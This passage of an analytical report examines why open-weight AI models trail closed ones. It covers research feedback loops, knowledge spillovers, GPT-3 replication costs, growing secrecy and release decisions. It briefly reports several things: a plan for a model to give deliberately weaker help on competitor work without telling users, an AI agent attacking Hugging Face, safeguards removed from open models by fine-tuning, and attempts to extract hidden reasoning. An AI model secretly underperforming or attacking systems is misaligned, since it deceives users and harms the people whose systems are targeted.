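| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | rating by a Claude model |

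Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It also warns that the 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times faster.

The last row comes from an index that Anthropic announced in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and Claude did none of it without human involvement. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude investigated how people carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated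 how much of each kind of work AI had done. The result could be too high if Claude models tend to overrate Claude's work. The 26% of work that Claude led may also account for less than 26% of the improvement in the next model, because the easiest tasks to hand over may matter least.

Anthropic judges the overall effect to be much more modest than the table suggests. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, it concludes that the model is not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and doesn't cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress caused by AI. Todd, who is outside the company, similarly concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers have become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress a great deal.

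One reason is that speeding up part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. Anthropic found that its engineers could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it. Research judgement may be another limit. In the test on 129 moments where the researcher had chosen badly, the best model of April 2026 made a better choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better than the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time.

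### Does the research loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. In their model this happens if

$$r \times u \times c > 1$$

Here $r$ is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from having a model one ECI point better, and $c$ is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *e*. The value of $r$ is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The value of $c$ is set at 6.5, the slope for compute, on the assumption that a gain in algorithmic efficiency helps as much as an equal gain in compute. The loop then sustains itself if $u$ is above about 0.15, meaning that each additional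 ECI point increases research effort by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate $u$ at 9%. They use a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, in which the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. They assume that AI gave little or no help in February 2025 and count 16 ECI points of progress since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Passing the threshold over the same period would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

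The true figure was probably lower than 9%. Anthropic itself thinks the poll overstated the gain, and the research organisation METR found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times in a wider survey of technical workers. Research also needs compute for experiments, which more productive programmers don't replace. But the figure is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful, so the latest ECI points may be worth more than the earlier ones. OpenAI says the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The calculation also leaves out revenue. In a fuller model, the effects of revenue and research add up, so they could pass the threshold together even if neither does alone.

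*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold, a "reproduction number" like the one for epidemics. Above 1, the effects of an improvement compound from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. A developer could cross the threshold before any acceleration became visible, so seeing none is only limited reassurance.

Even a loop too weak to cause an explosion can more than double a lag. With $u$ at 9%, the product is about 0.56, so every gain in algorithmic efficiency eventually brings a further gain 0.56 times as large (in logarithms), then another 0.56 times as large as that, and so on, for a total of 2.3 times the original gain. Suppose that a leader puts twice as much human effort and experiment compute into research as a follower, that both have the same training compute, and that neither learns anything from the other. Without help from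 AI, the leader's algorithms would eventually be twice as efficient, which gives a lag of 3 months with $G = 15$. If each company also used its own models for research, the ratio would eventually rise to 4.9 and the lag to 7 months. These numbers are at the high end, since they take the fourfold gain at face value, and the full effect would take years to build up.

### Buying the leader's help

In the same example, the lag goes back to 3 months if the follower can use the leader's model too. The leader gains from the research loop only to the extent that its staff have better AI than everyone else.

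Rivals can buy access to most closed models. If each point a model gains makes researchers 9% more productive, a company that relied on an open model 8 points behind the frontier would have researchers about half as productive as the leader's. Subscribing to a closed model closes much of that gap for ordinary programming, which is a large part of AI research.

Competitors face two main obstacles to using Anthropic's models this way. First, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview weeks before its launch, so the fourfold gain in the March poll came from a model that no competitor could use yet. Second, Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models. In the system card for Fable 5, which Willison (2026) quotes, the company also limited the model's help with work such as building training pipelines and designing AI chips. At first the model was to give weaker help without telling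 the user. Willison reports that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the restriction visible, with flagged requests going to the less capable Opus 4.8.

The restriction is narrow, so its effect is likely to be limited. Anthropic lists distributed training infrastructure, chip design and work on kernels (the low-level programs that run on AI chips), and a follower can still get help with most other programming. Anthropic also estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). This is weaker evidence of a limited effect, because so few people train frontier models that even a complete block on such work would affect only a tiny share of requests.

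Even with equal access, the leader can run more copies. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to Mint. A company with a tenth of the budget couldn't pay for that many. Cunningham and colleagues think experiments could become the bottleneck, in which case more AI researchers would help little without chips to test their ideas on. That would slow the loop for everyone, but it would also favor the company with the most chips.

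The loop may also speed up progress only in bursts. AI helps most with tasks that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and some of these leave little room for improvement. Code that already runs at half its maximum speed can only become twice as fast. A leader could gain several months this way and then lose them as followers make the same improvements.

### The loop around open models

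Publishing weights creates a different kind of feedback. Other companies run the model for their customers, fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task), or use it in research. If they publish what they learn, the original developer can use it in its next model without paying for the work.

The first part of this loop clearly exists. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs models for others, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for programmers at the end of March 2026. Brand says that open developers now give hosting companies the weights before release, and that the software changes needed to run a new model are often ready days or weeks ahead. A year earlier, hosts had to work out those changes themselves after the release. Hosts also compete to run the model faster. Other companies have fine-tuned many versions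 of Qwen and GLM, and Lambert expects that a fine-tuned Kimi K3 could match the best closed models in many specialised fields.

Evidence that the benefits return to the developer is weaker. The best evidence comes from Lambert, who says that when Meta's Llama was the strongest open model, researchers in the United States and China did their experiments on it, and that this work influenced later models. He adds that Meta never explained how. Researchers now use Qwen in the same way, and much published work on language models depends on its small versions. Lambert trains open models himself and his judgement is plausible, but nobody seems to have traced how much of a new Qwen or GLM model came from outsiders.

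Open developers also miss out on money and information that closed developers get from their users. When a customer runs Z.ai's GLM through Fireworks, Fireworks receives the payment and holds any record of what went wrong. If an outside researcher publishes an improvement, OpenAI and Anthropic can use it just as easily as Z.ai can. The original developer benefits most from work tied to its own design, such as faster software for running its models or a fine-tuning method that also works on the next version. A small company gains relatively more from such work, since a large one could have paid its own engineers to do it.

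Developers can capture more of the benefit by running a service alongside the published weights. Moonshot sells subscriptions to Kimi K3 for up to $200 a month. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, is designing its open models to work well with its fine-tuning service, Tinker, which lets it see what customers struggle with when they adapt a model. Restrictions on closed models may bring open models more users. When an AI agent attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack with GPT and Claude, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used the open model GLM instead.

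The size of the newest models weakens this loop. Brand notes that Kimi K3 needs a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips just to load its weights, which rules out most academic groups and makes fine-tuning difficult. Users also concentrate on a few successful models, so most open developers get little outside help. Lambert and Brand report that officials in Washington were considering ways to restrict the best Chinese open models. If American companies stopped using these models, the Chinese developers would lose some of the most capable outsiders now working on them.

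## The view that knowledge spreads and narrows the lag

A developer can keep its weights secret more easily than its methods. Researchers publish papers, change employers and talk to friends at other companies, and anyone who uses a new model can see what it does. On this view, followers learn most of what the leader knows within months. Economists use the term "spillover" for knowledge that one company pays for and others use for free.

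A follower that knows which ideas the leader tried and dropped can also save money by skipping them. Denain and Wu estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to something other than the final runs of released models. If half of that went to dead ends, a rival that knew which ones to avoid could have built the same models for a little over half the money.

### How methods get out

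Ben Cottier studied the spread of language models in 2022, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He uses "diffusion" for any case in which someone acquires a product of AI research, such as a trained model, a piece of code, a dataset or an idea. He considers four mechanisms:

- Open publication: the original developers make the product public or allow someone else to.
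- Replication: someone trains a model from scratch with the same architecture (the layout of its computations) and comes within 2% of the original's results on the same benchmarks.
- Incremental research: someone makes a small change to a known method and gets something comparable or better.
- Multiple discovery: two developers arrive at the same idea independently.

Multiple discovery limits what secrecy can achieve, although it isn't really a way for knowledge to spread. Keeping a finding secret delays rivals only until they discover it themselves. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have discovered the same things about six months later (90% confidence interval 1 to 18 months).

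A team can replicate a model without a full description of it. For example, the team may know only the general design and have to work out the rest by experiment. Incremental research requires even less information, because the team only has to build something as good and can fill the gaps with its own methods.

Staff who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, including which experiments failed. Ho cites researchers who moved from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a French company that has published the weights of many of its models. But the leaders also hire from followers and universities, often at much higher pay. Gossip probably helps the leaders too, since so many researchers work around San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reports that Google DeepMind is struggling to keep its top researchers. Such departures shorten open models' lag only if the researchers join a company that publishes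 weights.

Cottier left out leaks and espionage because they didn't seem to have played a part by 2022. They may matter more now. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* described a leak involving Anthropic's Mythos as a sign that the company's security was not good enough for models with dangerous capabilities. A follower who got a leaked method would still have to train a model, but leaked weights would end the lag for that model as soon as someone posted them.

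Finally, a follower can gain a lot just from knowing that something works. Ho calls this the "four minute mile" effect, because other runners broke four minutes soon after Roger Bannister first did. Before a breakthrough, a research director has to decide whether to use scarce chips on an idea that may fail. Afterwards, the director knows that some version of the idea works and can assign many people to it. A company that sells its models can't keep this knowledge secret.

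### GPT-3 and its replica

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight similar models to find out how long others took to build a similar model and what delayed them.

DeepMind was the fastest to catch up with GPT-3. It had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but published nothing about it for another year. A team at Meta was the first to succeed in deliberately replicating GPT-3. It released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. OPT-175B scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks, just close enough to count as a replication. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried earlier but ended up with a much smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B.

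Meta gave OPT-175B's weights only to researchers who applied for them, so it was not strictly open. Anyone could download BLOOM, a similar model that the BigScience collaboration released in the summer of 2022. But in mid-November 2022 Cottier was still 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was clearly better than GPT-3. The lag was therefore about two years if OPT-175B counts as open, and possibly longer if it doesn't.

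Cottier's estimates of what the original and the replica took are as follows, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| Total compute cost, including trial and error | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta spent an eighth as much as OpenAI and used fewer than half as many people, which fits the spillover view, but cheaper computing explains most of the difference in cost. Meta trained on Nvidia's A100 chip, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used. If Meta had also avoided most of OpenAI's failed attempts, its total cost should have fallen much further than the cost of its final run. Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, and its total about an eighth.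 For every dollar in the final run, OpenAI spent about $4.10 in total and Meta about $3.50. The intervals are too wide to put much weight on that difference, and the $49 million may not cover all the earlier research that convinced OpenAI to train such a large model. Still, these figures provide little evidence that Meta could skip the trial and error.

Cottier concludes that access to compute was the main obstacle for most developers, followed by the expertise to train models at that scale. Each can partly make up for a lack of the other. He estimates that a team with about $2 million for compute would have needed the talent and hardware of one of the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, it could have made more mistakes and would have needed only about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training fairly large models. Data was a minor cost by comparison,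 at roughly $660,000 for the unprocessed GPT-3 training set.

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3, but Cottier thinks they had not grasped how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with scale. After seeing what GPT-3 could do, they built their own. He therefore ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that did most to speed up the spread, ahead of donated computing time and free software for training large models. The announcement of GPT-3 helped rich rivals within months and poorer ones after two years, when chips had improved.

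### What each piece of information was worth

The GPT-3 case also gives rare estimates of how much particular disclosures matter. OpenAI published GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the number of layers and the size of each adjustment to the weights. It did not publish its training code. Cottier estimates the effects on later projects like this:

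| Information | Effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters published | saved EleutherAI 1 month | 0–3 months |
| All hyperparameters published | saves 8% of the total compute cost of a replica | 1–20% |
| No open training code available | delayed EleutherAI by 2 months | 1–6 months |
| No open training code available | delayed Meta by 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| No large open dataset, or code to prepare one | delayed EleutherAI by 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |

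The volunteers at EleutherAI lost about four times as much time to missing code as Meta did. Withholding such details therefore holds back small developers most, and the strongest open models now come from companies with enough engineers to write their own code.

A single idea can be worth far more. In March 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. By Cottier's estimate, following these laws cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 about threefold. Under the earlier formula for the lag, if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a saving of 8% is worth 11 days and a threefold saving is worth nearly five months. Such a finding is also hard to keep secret, because someone can pass on "use a smaller model and more text" in one sentence of conversation.

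Cottier adds that disclosures build on each other, which he calls a diffusion cascade. Even if a developer keeps its best model closed, others publish datasets, smaller models and software that make a similar model easier to build, so the leading developer can't stop the cascade alone.

### Faster cases: AlphaFold 2 and reasoning models

Two later breakthroughs spread more quickly. AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind showed its results in late 2020 but published the full method only on 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to matching it. According to Epoch AI, the academics knew the general design of AlphaFold 2 but not its specific architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. They knew that it used attention (a way of weighing how parts of the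 input relate to each other) and predicted structures directly from families of related sequences.

RoseTTAFold was a good copy of AlphaFold 2, but less accurate. On a standard measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one, it averaged 80.3% in a competition where AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%. By the definition of the lag used for language models, RoseTTAFold had not caught up after seven months. Ho's rough estimate is that it took half as much training compute, which may explain some of the shortfall. He guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still the more efficient of the two.

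OpenAI's o1 is the example closest to today's open models. OpenAI explained little about how it had trained o1, yet several developers had reasoning models within months, and DeepSeek published the weights of one, R1, about four months after o1-preview. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement, but this is hearsay, and Anthropic may already have been working on something similar. OpenAI had probably finished o1 well before announcing it, so the other developers were further behind than the release dates suggest.

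These ideas spread in months, while GPT-3 took two years, probably because they needed less compute. The RoseTTAFold team trained on 64 chips for four weeks. Developers could add reasoning to a language model they already had, as DeepSeek did with V3, instead of training a new one. Most of those who knew how to build a model like GPT-3 couldn't afford to. The comparison is imperfect because the AI industry was also much larger by 2024, with more companies able to act on a new idea. But all three cases fit the explanation that the spread of knowledge closes a gap quickly when developers lack only knowledge, and slowly when they also lack hardware.

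### Does the flow favour followers?

Ho doubts that copied methods can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, mainly because closed developers can copy methods from open ones too. DeepSeek, for example, developed and published two methods that OpenAI and Google can read about as easily as Moonshot can. Multi-head latent attention compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory, so long texts take less memory to process. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at a task and learns from how each compares with the group's average, which removes the need to train a second model to predict how well an attempt should score.

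It is hard to know how much the leading closed developers learn from open ones, because they say so little about their own methods. The benefit to other open developers is easier to see. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, uses multi-head latent attention in a design close to DeepSeek-V3's. Such sharing can keep a group of smaller companies competitive even if none of them learns anything from OpenAI.

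Ho's objection is correct but incomplete, because a leader with ten times the compute would be more than ten times ahead in effective compute if it also had better methods that nobody else knew. Spillovers can therefore greatly limit the lag without closing the part that comes from hardware. However, they can explain why the measured lag is shorter than a tenfold difference predicts only if followers learn more from leaders than leaders learn from them. The published record suggests the opposite, since DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their methods in long technical reports, while the leaders publish much less about theirs.

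Ho also points out that a follower who understands a new method on the day of release still has to train a model, which takes perhaps three months. During that time the frontier would gain 3.5 ECI points at its recent rate. If every improvement worked this way, the lag could never fall below three months. This constraint is serious for a new model trained from scratch. It applies less to methods that a developer can add to an existing model, and not at all to those that the follower learned before the leader's release, through rumour or its own research. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for early 2026 would leave followers only a month to work out what the leader had done, so some are probably starting earlier.

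Ho cites one economic estimate of spillovers in other industries, in which a company's market value rises by 2–3% when others working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. If that relationship held for much larger increases, a tenfold rise in others' spending would multiply the company's value by 1.6 to 2. Ho warns that market value isn't the same as effective compute, and nobody has tested the relationship at that scale. If spillovers did double a follower's effective compute relative to the leader's, a tenfold difference would shrink to fivefold, and the lag would fall from about 10 months to 7.

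### Are developers publishing less?

In 2022, Cottier gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more secretive about their language models, and they have. The developers in all of his case studies had published the architecture, hyperparameters and details of the training process, but OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out even the model's size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose parameter counts, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest models. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only 4. In 2020, the two groups were about equal.

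The most widely quoted measure of recent change is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023. The fall probably exaggerates the change, because the researchers replaced many of the indicators in 2025 and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Much of the rise in 2024 had also come from a new procedure that let companies submit unpublished information. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Many of the indicators, such as those on whistleblowers or usage policies, also cover information that would be of no use to a rival.

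Among companies scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, though both built their reputations on open models. OpenAI lost 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Wan and colleagues also find that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30 points, while their scores for Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI average about 40. Publishing weights evidently doesn't make a company open about everything else. But a company with a low score can still describe its architecture in detail, which is what other developers most want from DeepSeek.

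Google DeepMind also now holds back papers it considers strategic for six months and reviews them more strictly, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, which relays a Financial Times report of April 2025. One of its researchers could not imagine the company publishing the 2017 Transformer paper today, which introduced the design behind nearly all current language models. The policy seems to cover embarrassing results as well as valuable methods. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites researchers who say the company held back work showing that its models performed worse than others.

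Counts of papers are consistent with this, though most of them end in 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares how many papers on generative AI several institutions published between 2020 and 2024 and finds that, excluding Meta, the number fell most steeply at Google DeepMind. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with an industry author has fallen at five large AI conferences since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Industry papers now document their data and code better than before, possibly because companies publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage.

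Newer companies never published much. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis of 317 private AI companies that reached a value of over $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of all citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce most of their work, so it is better evidence about publishing in journals and conferences than about secrecy.

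AI companies have good commercial reasons to publish less. A drug company can patent a discovery and then publish it, as one researcher quoted by 许 points out, but an AI company usually gains little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the Transformer, but nobody pays it for them. Companies do occasionally disclose more. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures on the company's progress in pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) in November 2026. The site is a weak source, and rivals would learn more from such figures about what is achievable than about how to achieve it.

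The leading developers clearly publish less than they did in 2020, but the evidence for a sharp drop in 2025 is weaker. Followers have not obviously fallen behind as a result. Transformer reports that DeepSeek estimated its V4 model was three to six months behind the best models in April 2026. Either the leaders' papers mattered less than the spillover view implies, or followers now learn in other ways, including distillation.

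### What more secrecy could do

A small extension of the earlier formula shows how much secrecy could add to the lag. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute, invents nothing itself, and learns each of the leader's methods $d$ months late. Better methods multiply effective compute by about three each year, so the compute ratio is

$$k = 10 \times 3^{d/12}$$

With total growth of 15-fold a year, the lag in months is about $10.2 + 0.41d$, where $d$ is the delay in months. If a six-month delay like DeepMind's embargo applied to everything the follower needed, it would add roughly two and a half months to the lag, and a one-year delay would add roughly five. The follower's own research would reduce both figures.

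Multiple discovery limits $d$. If rivals would find a typical method themselves after six months, as Cottier estimates for GPT-3, even perfect secrecy adds only two and a half months. If they would take 18 months, the top of his interval, it adds more than seven months. The higher figure may be more accurate for open developers, because Cottier estimated how soon anyone would make the discovery, and the most likely candidates were other rich laboratories.

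Leaders can close channels other than papers. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning text of its models since o1, partly because a rival could train on it. A competitor's researchers could also learn from the text what habits the training had produced, such as checking an answer or starting again after a mistake. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that OpenAI shut down a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and attributed the campaign partly to people linked to Moonshot.

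If a company lets only a few people know how a model works, a departing employee takes less knowledge away, but colleagues also lose the chance to build on each other's results. A leading company whose main advantage is fast research may therefore not want to tighten its internal security.

Restrictions on changing jobs would be harder to impose. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. However, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI. These figures cover arrivals from every country, so they don't show how many Chinese researchers now stay at home. If many do, American companies will hire fewer people who know how DeepSeek and Moonshot work, and the Chinese companies will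 keep more of their experienced staff.

Open developers could also stop describing their methods while continuing to publish weights. The weights and the code needed to run a model reveal its architecture, but little about the training data, the failed experiments or the tasks used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Google would lose a free source of ideas, but other open developers would probably lose more, because they have less compute to rediscover the methods that DeepSeek or Moonshot had stopped publishing.

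## The view that developers' release decisions set the lag

A company that has caught up with last year's closed models shortens the lag only if it publishes its weights. On this view, compute and knowledge determine how far each developer trails the leader, and the lag is that of the best developer willing to publish. If developer $i$ is $L_i$ months behind the closed frontier and $P$ is the group of developers that publish their best models, the lag is

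$$L = \min_{i \in P} L_i$$

The lag can therefore change in a day, without any change in technology, when a strong company joins or leaves $P$. Ho, whose essay for Epoch AI mostly stresses compute, agrees that the lag depends a lot on which companies choose to publish. He thinks their choices are probably even harder to predict than the growth of compute, partly because companies keep changing their minds.

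### What one decision can change

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6 (ECI 151.6) on 20 April 2026, the model trailed Google's Gemini 3 Pro by five months. Twelve days earlier, Meta had released Muse Spark without its weights. Epoch AI gives Muse Spark an ECI of 155.1. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first closed model to pass that score, on 5 February 2026. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights at release, the lag that day would have been two months.

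From 20 April until Moonshot released K3 in July, the lag would have been 79 days (2.6 months) shorter. By the earlier formula with 15-fold annual growth, Moonshot would have needed 1.8 times as much effective compute to shorten the lag by the same amount.

Withholding a model can affect the lag just as much. If Moonshot had kept K2.6 closed, no open model on Epoch AI's list would yet have passed GPT-5, and the lag on 20 April would have been at least 8.4 months. But DeepSeek introduced V4 the same month, so another open model might soon have taken K2.6's place.

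The scores are too uncertain to give these figures to the nearest month. Epoch AI's range is 151.5 to 163.7 for Muse Spark and 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6, and the ranges for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 overlap with both. If Muse Spark's true score is at the bottom of its range, it is no higher than the best estimate for K2.6, and publishing Muse Spark would have changed almost nothing. However, the ranges may overstate the uncertainty about which model is better. Most of them extend much further above the best estimate than below it, which suggests that some of the error is common to all the models and cancels out when they are compared.

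The next table shows the same calculation for five releases. The last column gives the time since a closed model first passed the new model's score.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Release | ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | open | 5 August 2025 | 140.8 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | closed | 31 March 2026 | 149.1 | 7.8 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | closed | 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | 2.0 |
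| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | open | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | open | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 |

Only Meta's and Moonshot's decisions affected the lag much. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5, which scores 9 points higher and took about 13 times as much compute to train. Publishing gpt-oss-120b did not raise the top score among open models, because Alibaba had published Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scores higher, eleven days earlier. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen 3.6 Plus closed also made little difference, because that model scored less than a point higher than the open Kimi K2.5.

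The Muse Spark example also works only if Meta would have built the same model had it planned to give it away. A company that expects no revenue from a model may spend less on it and so fall further behind the frontier. This makes it hard to separate the effect of release decisions from the effect of budgets.

### Why companies publish weights

Some of the reasons are matters of principle. Ho summarises a July 2024 essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. It argued that open models protect privacy, that outside scrutiny makes them safer, and that the AI community would help to improve Meta's models. The privacy argument is that a hospital, for example, can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to the developer. The hospital also doesn't depend on one supplier, who could raise the price or withdraw the model.

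Scientific culture also influences release decisions. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers at Chinese laboratories who see open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. Many of them also argue that progress depends on others being able to build on their work.

Developers also publish models for commercial reasons. Publishing is a cheap way to reach users, especially for a company that few people outside its own country know. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers, who accounted for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of the new fine-tuned models on the site were based on Chinese models. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since nobody can count what people run on their own machines. A widely used model also helps with recruiting,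 because researchers like to work on models that their peers know.

The developer can then sell something else to these users. Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, hopes that companies and governments that adopt Qwen will rent its computers to run it. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model. DeepSeek has no large cloud business, but it has reportedly installed models on the premises of public bodies in China. At least 72 local government agencies were using DeepSeek models by March 2025, according to one report. Meinhardt and colleagues are unsure how much money any of this will bring in.

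Publishing a model can also lower the price of a rival's product. Any company with enough chips can serve an open model, so hosts compete and the price falls towards the cost of running it. This hurts companies that rely on selling access to their models and helps companies that earn their money elsewhere, such as Meta, which sells advertising, and Nvidia, which sells chips to whoever runs the models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that Nvidia is working with AI developers to expand access to open models.

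Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, writes that part of the market is already switching to Chinese models. By his loose estimate, they offer 90% of the capabilities of American models at a fraction of the cost.

The commercial reasons to publish a model are strongest for a company that is behind. If its model is no better than the open models already available, few customers will pay extra for it, so the company loses little revenue by publishing. A model that beats every open rival can earn a premium, which its developer gives up by publishing. Companies should therefore become less willing to publish as they approach the frontier. Open models would then stay some months behind even if many companies had the chips and skill to match the leaders.

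The five releases in the table give this explanation mixed support. Meta withheld the model that was closest to the frontier, which fits the explanation. But Alibaba withheld Qwen 3.6 Plus when it was nearly eight months behind the closed frontier and barely ahead of the best open model.

### What licences can restrict

Chinese developers have loosened the licences on their models' weights. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Alibaba limited some of its Qwen2.5 models to research in 2024, and that DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3. In 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the weights, including for profit. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 adds the condition that a company must credit the model if its product has more than 100 million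 monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month.

A licence affects who can build a business on a model, but it doesn't change the lag as measured here, because anyone can still download the weights. Large companies usually obey licences, since they have reputations and assets to lose, but a licence does little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence explicitly forbade it.

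Moonshot and Z.ai have also agreed to share revenue with American cloud providers that host their models, such as Amazon Web Services, according to Xataka's *Entre expandir sus modelos de IA por todo el mundo o protegerlos*. If such agreements earn developers enough money, they weaken the commercial case for keeping a model closed.

### Why companies withhold weights

Besides losing revenue, a developer that publishes its weights helps its competitors. They can start from the published model instead of training their own, or generate as much training data from it as they like without anyone cutting off their access.

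The developer also loses control over how people use the model. Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, and that users can remove a model's safeguards cheaply through fine-tuning. Users can even weaken the safeguards by accident. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

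But one company's caution does little to lengthen the lag. As Özcan and colleagues note, another company can freely publish a model that the first would consider too dangerous, with hardly any testing. By the formula above, the lag depends on the least cautious capable developer. Fear of misuse would lengthen the lag only if all the leading open developers shared it, or if a government forced them to act on it.

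Some Chinese developers have recently begun to reduce dangerous abilities in their models instead of withholding the models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 for security risks and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August.

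Developers can do this by leaving material on attacks out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, calls this a good balance between cost and effectiveness but not a perfect solution. Someone with the weights and suitable data could train some of the missing skills back in. If the practice spreads, the lag in hacking ability could still grow while the lag in general capability stays the same.

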